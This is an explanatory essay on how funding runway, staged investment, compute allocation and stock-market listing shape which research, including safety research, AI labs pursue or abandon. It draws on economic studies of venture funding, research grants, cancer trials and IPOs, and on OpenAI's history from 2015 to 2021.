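# How funding runway and fundraising pressure shape which research AI labs pursue or abandon

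## How AI labs are paid for and what a research direction costs them

AI labs are organisations that build and study artificial intelligence models. The largest, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (which belongs to Google). A frontier lab has to pay researchers and obtain access to data centres full of specialised chips long before anyone knows whether the resulting model will work or sell. The money for this usually comes from someone outside the lab, who can usually stop providing it.

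A lab has more ideas than it can afford to try. Its work includes capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model pursue what its developers intend or for checking whether it does. A research bet is a direction that gets staff and computing power before anyone knows whether it will work. It is hard to tell from outside how far money determines which bets a lab makes or drops, because labs seldom publish their internal budgets and money is almost never the only reason for a decision.

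### Runway, burn and funding rounds

Burn is the cash an organisation spends beyond what it takes in over a given period. Runway is the time it can keep operating before its cash runs out, calculated by dividing cash in the bank by monthly burn. Suppose a lab has $600 million and burns $50 million a month, giving it a runway of 12 months. If its researchers start a new direction that costs another $10 million a month, burn rises to $60 million and the runway falls to 10 months. If instead the lab gains customers who bring in $10 million a month more than they cost to serve, burn falls to $40 million and the runway rises to 15 months.

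The lab cannot spend all 12 months on research and then look for money, because a funding round, in which a company raises money by selling shares to investors, takes time to negotiate. If the round takes four months and the managers want three months of cash left in case the talks fail, they have to open talks by the end of month five. Whatever they hope to show investors at the outset has to exist by then. An experiment that produces its result in month nine is too late to help, however good the result is.

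A very large lab's runway is harder to calculate, because the lab commits to future spending based on a guess about future sales. A runway that looks long at the current rate of spending can be short once next year's contracts begin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab orders computing capacity before the demand for it exists. If it orders $1 trillion a year of capacity and revenue reaches only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

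### Who pays, and what they can withhold

Investors buy shares hoping the company will be worth more later. They can refuse to join the next round or split one investment into instalments, a practice called staged investment. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met", which the companies did not disclose. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, citing an analysis of the deal documents by the news site GeekWire, reports that a stock market listing before 2029 would also release the $35 billion, and that the end of the two companies' cloud partnership would cancel it. Google made a similar deal with Anthropic two months later. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports terms of $10 billion in cash at once and $30 billion more if Anthropic hits performance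 targets.

Unusually, these investors can withhold chips as well as cash. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its suppliers might put their own needs first. Lenders also provide funding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data-centre plans that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have no claim on a lab's future success and want to be paid on the agreed dates.

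A lab inside a parent company gets its money from the parent instead of from funding rounds. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab draw on the cash flows of Google and Meta, which can withhold budget and hardware. According to Epoch AI, the parents divide their chips among their frontier labs, their cloud customers and other internal uses. Outsiders know little about how the chips are split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Researchers at these labs are also still subject to the preferences of the company that funds them. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, clashed with the company's leaders over research direction and left to found a start-up working on models with real-world reasoning, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

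A lab doesn't have to repay the revenue it earns from customers, and those customers get no vote. But customers want a fast, reliable product now, and they can leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts customers' freedom to leave with Anthropic's computing contracts, some of which last up to 20 years.

Once a lab lists on the stock market, its shareholders can sell at any time. If the share price falls, the lab raises less from its next sale of shares, and its employees' shares lose value. However, under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects most of the board and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other questions. Outside shareholders can therefore complain or sell their shares, but they can't direct the company.

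Donors and governments ask for no financial return. A donor typically gives a grant for a stated purpose and period, and can decline to renew it. A government may also pay through contracts with deliverables, or provide time on a public supercomputer. This money suits work that no customer would buy, but it rarely covers the cost of training a frontier model, which Axios put at hundreds of millions of dollars and approaching $1 billion.

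### Compute as the internal currency

Inside a lab, researchers compete less for cash than for compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and a lab cannot quickly buy more. Fortune (2026) reported that chips are scarce even inside Nvidia, which designs most of them, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating them "pain and suffering". Because the supply is more or less fixed in any given month, giving more to capability research, safety research or inference (running finished models for customers) leaves less for the other two. The shares can also change quickly. OpenAI reassessed its allocation every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), whose sources said the main alignment team received far less compute than the company had promised.

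Amodei gave Patel a toy model of a lab's finances. A lab pays $100 billion for a year of compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, and it makes a profit of $50 billion. But the lab buys the compute before it knows the demand, so higher demand raises profit and leaves less compute for research. If serving customers takes $60 billion of the compute, then at the same ratio of revenue to serving compute, revenue reaches $180 billion and profit $80 billion, while research falls to $40 billion. If serving takes only $30 billion, research gets $70 billion and the lab loses $10 billion.

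Amodei concluded that demand, rather than the lab, sets the split. That goes a little too far, since a lab can protect research by raising prices or turning customers away. But doing so would mean giving up revenue, and Amodei also argued that increasing the research share has diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 70 percent allows a model only about 1.4 times as large, with a small gain in quality.

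The actual split of compute spending is known only roughly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put spending on inference, which is running models for customers, at $1.8 billion. Of each dollar OpenAI spent on compute that year, about 66 cents therefore went to experiments and other research, 7 cents to final training runs and 26 cents to inference.

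By 2025 the customers' share had grown, with OpenAI using about half its compute for research and development and half for inference, Epoch AI estimates. Research still had more compute than before because the total had grown so much. Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports of the company's projections. No comparable breakdown of final training runs exists for 2025. If they still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, the split would be roughly 45 percent for experiments, 5 percent for final runs and 50 percent for customers.

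Final runs probably account for a small share of research compute spending at more than one company. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese labs that had to publish their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Three companies is a small sample, and the estimates measure dollars rather than calculations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

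Epoch AI's categories do not separate safety research from capability research, and the boundary would be hard to draw, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better may serve both. The figures do give a rough idea of what a research direction costs. A direction that needs only small experiments draws on the largest category of spending, where it competes with many others. An alignment method that has to be tested on a model at or near the largest size needs either a large training run of its own or a place in the final run, where a mistake could spoil the product.

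### Running out of money, impressing investors and keeping up with rivals

*Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted Anthropic struggles to balance its mission with commercial pressure. "Commercial pressure" can mean at least three things, and they affect research in different ways.

A lab that fears running out of money plans less far ahead. The hypothetical lab at month five has reason to drop any research that won't cut costs or bring in cash before the end of the year, even if all its researchers believe in it.

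A lab with plenty of cash may still need to impress its next investor, which can mean spending more on a result outsiders can judge, or spending less overall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on compute, and contrasted that spending with Anthropic's discipline. A lab in OpenAI's position has a reason to trim its research even if it isn't short of cash.

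Competitive pressure persists even when a lab has plenty of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion, yet he reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Fear of running out of money cannot explain that priority, but the need to impress investors might explain some of it, because the statement comes from a document written to sell shares. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman treats building data centres as central to how OpenAI will win.

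More than one of these pressures can shape a single decision. Amodei says no lab puts all its compute into training because, without revenue, it could not raise money or sign for next year's compute. He says no lab puts it all into serving customers because it would fall behind and lose them. The pressures are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A large donation would end the fear of running out of money, and a patient owner would end the need to court investors, but a lab with both would still face competition from other labs.

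### What counts as evidence that money changed a research choice

In March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator that was far more popular than the company had planned for. Brockman later said that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes his remarks at length.

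The compute was reallocated when the customers arrived, but that timing is by itself only weak evidence of financial pressure. Frontier labs raise money so often that almost any decision falls close to a funding round.

Reasons given at the time, in internal messages or announcements, are stronger evidence than later recollections. Brockman spoke months afterwards in a company video, and Gizmodo's writer interpreted his remarks as both a plea for investors to keep paying for data centres and an excuse for falling behind Google. There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI moved the compute, but his account of why it had too little deserves more caution.

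A lab may also abandon a direction for reasons other than funding. The obvious explanation is that the idea did not work, and another is that the people who believed in it left. For the image launch, the best alternative explanation is a shortage of chips, which no amount of money could have fixed within a week.

Comparing labs with different sources of money can help show whether a shortage of chips or pressure to raise funds is displacing research. Nvidia's researchers are also short of chips, even though Nvidia makes them and doesn't need venture capital. This suggests that the shortage is the better explanation. The image launch is therefore good evidence that serving customers can displace research, but poor evidence about the effect of runway. No such comparison isolates the effect of funding, because labs also differ in talent and strategy, and a parent company has its own products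 to promote. The most convincing case would be one in which a lab dropped work that was going well, said at the time that it could not afford to continue, and a better-funded lab then completed the same work.

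## Why investors who pay in stages favour early, visible results

Investors who pay in stages can decide on each instalment after seeing the results of the last. Investors in AI labs do this whenever a lab comes back for another funding round, and sometimes within a single deal, as Google did with Anthropic. Paying in stages protects them from spending heavily on failures, but it also gives them a reason to prefer research that shows results early, even when slower research has the same odds of success and the same payoff.

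### Two projects with the same odds

A made-up example shows how large this preference can be. Two projects each cost $10 million for a first stage and $90 million for a second, and each has a 10 percent chance of paying $1.1 billion at the end. They differ only in when investors learn whether the idea works, which is after the first stage in the early-result project and after the full $100 million is spent in the late-result project.

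An investor in the early-result project spends $10 million and, nine times out of ten, stops there. One time in ten, the investor pays the other $90 million and collects $1,100 million. The project is worth −10 + 0.1 × (1,100 − 90) = $91 million. An investor in the late-result project pays $100 million whatever happens, so that project is worth −100 + 0.1 × 1,100 = $10 million. The early-result project is worth $81 million more because its investor has a 90 percent chance of saving $90 million. This extra worth, which comes from being able to stop paying when early results are bad, is called option value.

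Both projects are still worth funding. But even a sound project may not get its next instalment, perhaps because markets have fallen or the investor has lost money elsewhere. Economists call this financing risk. If the probability of losing funding is q, and a project that loses it is worth nothing, the early-result project is worth −10 + (1 − q) × 101 and the late-result project −10 + (1 − q) × 20.

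| Chance that the next round fails to come | Early-result project ($ million) | Late-result project ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91 | 10 |
| 25% | 65.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 40.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 15.3 | −5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −8 |

A sensible investor drops the late-result project once q reaches 50 percent. The early-result project survives until q is about 90 percent.

Impatience hurts late-result projects even more than financing risk does. If the investor values the final payoff at 10 percent less because it is some years away, the late-result project is worth −$1 million, so nobody funds it. The early-result project is still worth $80 million.

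An early result can be valuable even if it is unreliable. If the first-stage test passes every sound idea but also half of the bad ones, the project is worth $50.5 million. If the test rejects every bad idea but also half of the sound ones, the project is worth $40.5 million. That is still four times the value of the late-result project, so a rational investor would choose this test over no test, even though it means abandoning half of the sound ideas they fund.

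### Where safety research fits

People who worry about investors' effect on AI safety can argue that safety research often resembles the late-result project. For example, a method meant to keep a model honest when it is more capable than the people checking it may work on small models but fail on large ones, so the decisive test comes last and uses the most compute. Success is also hard to show, because it consists largely of bad things not happening. A capability gain is easier to show investors, through a higher test score or a public demonstration like those OpenAI gave in its early years.

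However, plenty of safety research gives early results. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a small model and learn fairly quickly whether a detection method finds it. Training a model to follow instructions better also improves the product. Some capability research is slow too, since a new model design may show its advantage only in a model so large that testing it costs as much as a full training run.

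This objection seems right, and it narrows the argument. Staged funding puts research with late results at a disadvantage, whatever the research is for. It should therefore affect which safety projects labs choose, as well as how they choose between safety and capability research. Among safety projects, it should favour alignment methods that researchers can test on small models over those they can't.

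Safety research has another disadvantage, unrelated to timing. If a lab finds a way to prevent accidents, its rivals and the public benefit too, without paying the lab's investors. Suppose investors receive only half of the $1,100 million. The late-result project then loses them $45 million, while the early-result project still earns them $36 million. More patient investors would not fix this, because they would never receive the other half.

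### When the next round may not come

In the illustration, q is given. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models why rational investors would abandon a sound company. In the model, all investors have the same information, and there is always enough total capital to fund every worthwhile project. A start-up pays a fixed sum for each attempt to clear a hurdle, such as making a technology work. After an attempt, the start-up may fail outright, meet a company that wants to buy it, or need money for another attempt. Investors also see a public signal about whether other investors are likely to put in money next time.

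If each attempt is a good bet by itself, an investor should pay for today's attempt even if nobody will pay for tomorrow's. But then tomorrow's investor should pay too, so the fear of a missing round is unfounded and shouldn't stop either of them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain how the fear can still deter investment by lowering the price at which the start-up can sell itself. A company about to run out of cash cannot hold out for a good offer, and the buyer has less reason to fear it as a competitor. The prospect of a funding drought therefore lowers what the company is worth now, sometimes by enough that investors are right to refuse. An earlier version of the work, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011), compares this to a bank run, in which people withdraw because they expect others to.

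The values used in the model's charts illustrate the size of the effect. Each attempt costs 100 and has a 20 percent chance of outright failure, a 50 percent chance of attracting a buyer and a 30 percent chance of ending in a request for more money. The buyer pays 300 if investors are still funding such companies and 100 if they have stopped. A good or bad market has an 80 percent chance of lasting into the next period, and investors discount the future at 10 percent a period. With these values, the model's equations make a start-up with the same technology worth 50 if funding is always available, about 23 in a good market that might turn, and about −35 in a bad market.

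A richer investor solves the problem only if they can pay for every future attempt alone. An investor with enough money for two attempts still has to decide whether to pay for the second, and faces the same odds as an outsider would, so if outsiders are right to refuse, the investor is too. At a 10 percent return, a venture that uses $5 million a period needs a backer willing to dedicate $50 million to it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf infer that research should be steadier inside large companies with plenty of cash than at start-ups.

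With the same values, a binding promise to fund a second attempt adds about 16 to the start-up's value, as long as the promise lapses if the technology fails. But a court may be unable to tell whether the technology has failed or investors have lost confidence, and founders usually want to carry on. If they spend the second 100 whether or not the technology has failed, losing the chance to stop lowers the start-up's value by about 18, so the promise leaves it about 2 worse off than before.

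Investors try to get around this with milestones, results that outsiders can see and judge. A milestone contract obliges the investor to pay if the company has done well, even if the market has done badly. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that these contracts rarely cover more than one future round, and that innovative projects often lack a clear milestone. A lab that wants this protection has a reason to choose research whose success can be defined in a contract.

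Their main conclusion is that financing risk does the most harm to ventures with the most option value. They compare a coal power plant with a refinery for a new biofuel. The coal plant needs no experiments, so its backers can commit all the money at the start and ignore the market after that. The refinery needs pilot and demonstration plants first, and its backers want to see how each one performs before paying for the next. The refinery therefore has to raise money repeatedly, and any round could fall in a bad year.

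This seems to contradict the two-project illustration, where financing risk stops the late-result project first. Which project is more exposed depends on whether anyone will pay the whole cost up front. Backers learn nothing from the first stage of the late-result project, so they lose nothing by committing all $100 million at once, and the project is then worth $10 million whatever the market does. Committing everything to the early-result project at once would cut its value from $91 million to $10 million, so its backers do better to pay in stages until q passes about 80 percent, which leaves the project exposed to the market for longer.

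Research that produces results late is therefore vulnerable unless its funder commits all the money up front. Frontier labs have difficulty finding such funders because the sums are large and the expected return can be small. OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $5 billion in 2024. In the illustration, the late-result project earns an expected $10 million on $100 million of spending, while the early-result project earns an expected $91 million on expected spending of $19 million.

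### Start-ups first funded in busy markets

If financing risk holds back unusual ventures, investors should back more of them when money is plentiful. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tests this on 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. The study follows the companies until the end of 2010 and compares them by how many other start-ups raised their first money in the same quarter.

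Start-ups from busier quarters failed more often. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20 to 35 percent. But among the companies that reached the stock market, the same move was associated with a value about $54 million higher on the day of listing, compared with a median of $151 million. Companies from busy quarters also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

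Companies funded during booms fail more often, but their successes are bigger. This pattern fits riskier bets better than the usual explanation that investors get careless and fund bad companies, which would account only for the extra failures. Inexperienced investors entering the market weren't the whole explanation either, because the same investors changed what they funded as the market changed. The larger successes came mainly from the most experienced investors. "In hot times, everything that would have been funded before gets funded", Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, along with more radical things.

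Cause and effect are still hard to separate, since a new technology can attract money and be risky at the same time. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked at money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyout funds and venture capital together, so a good period for buyouts brings venture capitalists cash that has little to do with new inventions. The effects were larger when the analysis used only the variation in venture funding linked to buyout fundraising. This is decent evidence that money itself changes what investors fund, but it fails if buyout fundraising predicts how risky inventions will be two years later.

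By the same logic, a lab's strangest and slowest projects should be most at risk when investors stop competing to fund the lab. The start-up data can't confirm this, because they cover which companies investors chose, not what those companies then worked on.

### Biologists with time to fail

Funding in stages affects researchers' choices as well as investors'. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway. He later wrote that he would have lost his funding without strong results by the time the grant came up for renewal. He got those results within four years and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

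Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to ask how many researchers would have taken the safer course. Manso had already developed a theory of how to pay people to explore untested approaches instead of refining known ones, in which the best contract tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Tolerance lets researchers try things that will probably look bad at first, and the later reward keeps them from coasting. The funder should also promise not to stop after poor early results, even when stopping would make sense by then, because researchers who expect to lose their funding won't explore. Good feedback along the way helps them give up on hopeless ideas sooner.

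The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, appoints biologists for about five years and typically renews them at least once. They can change direction, and those whose appointments end get two more years of money to wind down. The standard NIH grant, by contrast, typically ran for three years and paid for a defined project. HHMI also tolerated slow starts in practice, as a scientist's achievements during the first term had no clear effect on the chance of renewal, while achievements during the second term did.

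Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners who depended mainly on NIH grants. They dropped anyone without a reasonable match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They weighted the comparison so that the groups had similar records beforehand, and measured how each group's output changed.

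Appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator was associated with 39 percent more papers than a comparison group produced, and 97 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work. The two groups had similar output for about three years, and the HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme at year three would have seen little or no benefit.

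The flops are the best reason to believe that the grants changed behaviour, because if the committee had merely picked future stars, we would not expect them to fail more often. But HHMI did not assign the grants at random, and the committee may have picked people who were about to take risks anyway. HHMI scientists also had more money than the others and did not publish more papers per dollar. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and, like Azoulay and colleagues, doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite.

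A much larger study at least partly supports the claim about short grants. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points below those of the safest tenth, depending on the measure of risk. Novel work, however, had higher renewal rates. Reviewers seem to have penalised an uneven record, or work that broke with what the scientist or the field had done before. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be sensible, since a funder should screen out bad risks, but they find signs that it was too large.

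### Cancer drugs with long trials

Cancer research illustrates what happens when results take longer to arrive. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. That takes a few years at most for advanced cancer, but it can take decades for early cancer because most of those patients survive for a long time anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in the same year. A private company funded the trial for advanced disease, which took 3 years, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the trial for early disease, which took 18 years.

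They then counted trials across all types of cancer from 1973 to 2011. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a survival rate of about 70 percent, had just over 6,000, and prevention had about 500. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer made little difference.

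Early cancer may offer fewer good ideas to test, so the counts don't prove that delay is to blame. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers for which regulators accept surrogate endpoints, which are measurements other than survival, as evidence that a drug works. Trials of early cancer don't have to be long when companies can use these endpoints. In those cases, longer survival wasn't associated with less research, so a shortage of good ideas is an unlikely explanation.

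Budish and colleagues also compared private with public funding. Both supported fewer trials when results took longer, which is reasonable, since a cure that arrives sooner is worth more. But private funding fell significantly more steeply. US regulators had approved six drugs and other technologies to prevent cancer, and all six relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

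The private shortfall may arise because companies are too impatient or because of how the patent system works. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file when they discover a drug, so a long trial leaves them less time to sell it without competition. The study can't separate the two explanations. Data on who funded the trials were also missing for about half of them, although that would distort the comparison only if the gaps were related to survival.

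Safety research could use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. If a small, quick test reliably predicted how an alignment method would behave on the largest models, researchers could show results early, and impatient investors might fund the work. But a bad test would direct money to methods that pass it and then fail on the largest models.

### Companies that list on the stock market

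A stock market listing brings in a lot of money at once and replaces a few large investors with many who can sell at any time. Companies often choose to list just after a breakthrough, so comparing their innovation before and after would show a decline even if listing had no effect. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that had filed to list, some of which went ahead while others withdrew.

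The decision to withdraw might also reflect a company's prospects, so Bernstein used movements in technology shares to isolate the decision's effect. A company was more likely to call off its listing if technology shares fell in the two months after it filed. Such a fall shouldn't affect the quality of the company's research over the next five years except through that decision. As a check, Bernstein looked at two-month share movements at other times, when companies weren't deciding whether to list, and found no effect on later research.

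Listing on a stock exchange made companies' patents about 40 percent less novel, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change, so companies were doing as much research as before, but of a more conventional kind. They also bought more patents. Acquisitions supplied almost a third of their patents in the five years after listing, and these were better than the ones the companies produced themselves. According to Andrews (2013), who described the research for Stanford's business school, the study covered nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003. Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave if their company listed, and patent quality fell by 48 percent among those who stayed.

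Novelty may have fallen because inventors became rich and lost interest, or because companies used the new money to sell what they already had. Bernstein (2011), in an earlier draft, gives more weight to the explanation that managers worry about their jobs and so prefer projects that are easy to explain to shareholders. The evidence is that novelty fell less, and fewer inventors left, when the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders.

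If that explanation is right, a lab's governance should matter a good deal. Anthropic's shareholders can't replace its board, so its managers should feel less of this pressure than managers at the average newly listed company, though they would still want a good share price.

In *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), Bernstein warns that the findings cover only what happens after a company lists. They don't show that listings are bad for innovation overall, because the chance of a profitable listing may be why investors funded the company at all.

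### The case for stopping early

Another strong argument for staged investment is that many unusual projects would never start without it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so no sensible investor would fund it in one go. Suppose, however, that an experiment has a 10 percent chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10 percent, and that bad news would mean the idea is hopeless. After good news, the investor would put in $11 million for an expected return of $100 million, an expected profit of $89 million. A 10 percent chance of that profit makes the experiment worth up to $8.9 million.

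The option to stop funding is especially useful when nobody can predict which companies will succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that partners at one successful venture capital firm scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and how the companies turned out was only 0.1, and nearly 60 percent of the investments returned less than the firm had put in. Investors whose early judgments are this unreliable have good reason to wait for evidence before investing more.

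Safety research needs this discipline as much as other research does. A lab that never stops an alignment project will tie up compute and researchers in methods that don't work and delay work on better ones. Researchers who lose funding often blame an impatient investor when the idea was bad.

This is hard to reconcile with Manso's advice to tolerate early failure. A funder who promises to continue whatever happens encourages researchers to be bold, but gives up the option to stop. In the two-project illustration, that promise reduces the value of the early-result project from $91 million to $10 million, and a slightly worse project would not get started. Tolerance helps most when researchers would otherwise play safe, while stopping early helps most when they would be bold anyway and the main danger is wasting money on failures. It is unclear which case describes a frontier lab's safety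 researchers.

Even when investors stage their funding well, staging draws them towards fields with cheap experiments. Industry observers estimate that cloud computing and other tools cut the cost of an internet company's first test from about $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade. These tools did much less to cut costs in biotechnology. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that because venture capital is limited in the short run, money flows to wherever tests have become cheap, whether or not society most needs new ideas there.

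Cheaper tests can also make expensive projects worth funding. In the example, cutting the experiment's cost from $8.9 million to $5.5 million lets an investor afford a second stage of $45 million instead of $11 million. An alignment method that needs a huge final test is therefore more likely to be funded if its first test is small and cheap, provided that the small test helps predict the result of the large one.

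### From biotech and software to AI labs

None of these studies is about AI labs. The cancer result probably applies to them least well, because part of it may come from patents, and frontier labs depend much more on staying ahead of rivals than on a 20-year patent monopoly. Labs do have a similar problem, since a model can lose its lead within months and a slow project may finish after its commercial value has gone, but we can't infer the size of the effect in AI from its size in drugs.

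The grant studies cover researchers who choose their own projects and answer directly to a funder. In a frontier lab, managers stand between researchers and investors. Managers can pay for slow work out of revenue or hide it in a large budget, so someone who invests in the whole lab may never know about it. They can also pass investors' impatience on to researchers who have never met an investor.

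The timescales also differ. The HHMI scientists needed four or five years to pull ahead. A patient funder of AI research might see results sooner, because AI experiments run faster than experiments on mice, but rivals will have released many new models in the meantime.

The start-ups in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's work depended on venture capitalists who wanted a profit on their shares, but some of the largest investors in AI labs also sell them chips or cloud computing, and may keep investing for reasons unrelated to the lab's latest results. The companies in Bernstein's study were mostly much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Patents are also a poor measure of research at companies that keep much of their best work secret.

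The reasoning behind the two-project illustration applies in any industry where a funder can stop paying and some projects show results sooner than others. It should apply most strongly to a young lab that has little revenue and needs the next instalment to survive, which describes OpenAI in its first years better than OpenAI today.

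## OpenAI from 2015 to 2021: public demonstrations, fundraising and the end of robotics

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to be funded by donations. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before Google did and to share the benefits widely. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

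The lab's money was less secure than it looked. Shortly before the launch, Musk argued that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. Two years later, according to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had provided 70 percent of the cash.

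Most of what outsiders know about these years comes from the dispute between Musk and OpenAI. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission, and OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing emails chosen to show that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with emails from the court filings, but the news site GeekWire cautions that the exhibits filed by Musk's side are also a partial record, selected to support his claims. Neither side was trying to explain why the lab chose its research projects. The emails also leave out some relevant discussions, since Altman told Musk in 2018 that he preferred not to write about fundraising by email.

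In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the case without ruling on its merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the first donors asked for

In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI should "achieve something significant in the next 6 to 9 months" to show that it was serious. He said it didn't have to be a huge breakthrough, as long as talented people around the world took notice. He wanted to attract recruits rather than investors. Altman had heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff.

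Sutskever replied the same day, saying the lab could produce a "conventionally significant result" in that time because its people were already very good. He said a result that changed the field would be harder, riskier and slower, but that he had a plan for that too. The donor wanted something early and visible, and Sutskever thought he could supply it without giving up the slower work, so the exchange doesn't show that he dropped any research.

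In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send a team to help fix Autopilot, the driver-assistance system at his car company, Tesla. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says Sutskever, Brockman and two colleagues spent significant time on it, and that Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. This is one side's account, but if it is right, OpenAI's main donor took some of its best researchers away from the lab's own work.

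Companies that gave the lab cheap computing wanted publicity. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of compute for $10 million, and in the draft terms it asked the lab to test Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand within days.

### How compute became the main expense

When Musk asked for a quick result in 2016, Sutskever wrote that AI lacked key ideas and that top people produce them. He thought money for hardware, such as large clusters of chips, helped but mattered less.

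By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly", he told Musk. A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many small experiments at once, so a university lab could compete with Google on any single experiment. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. This let them run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

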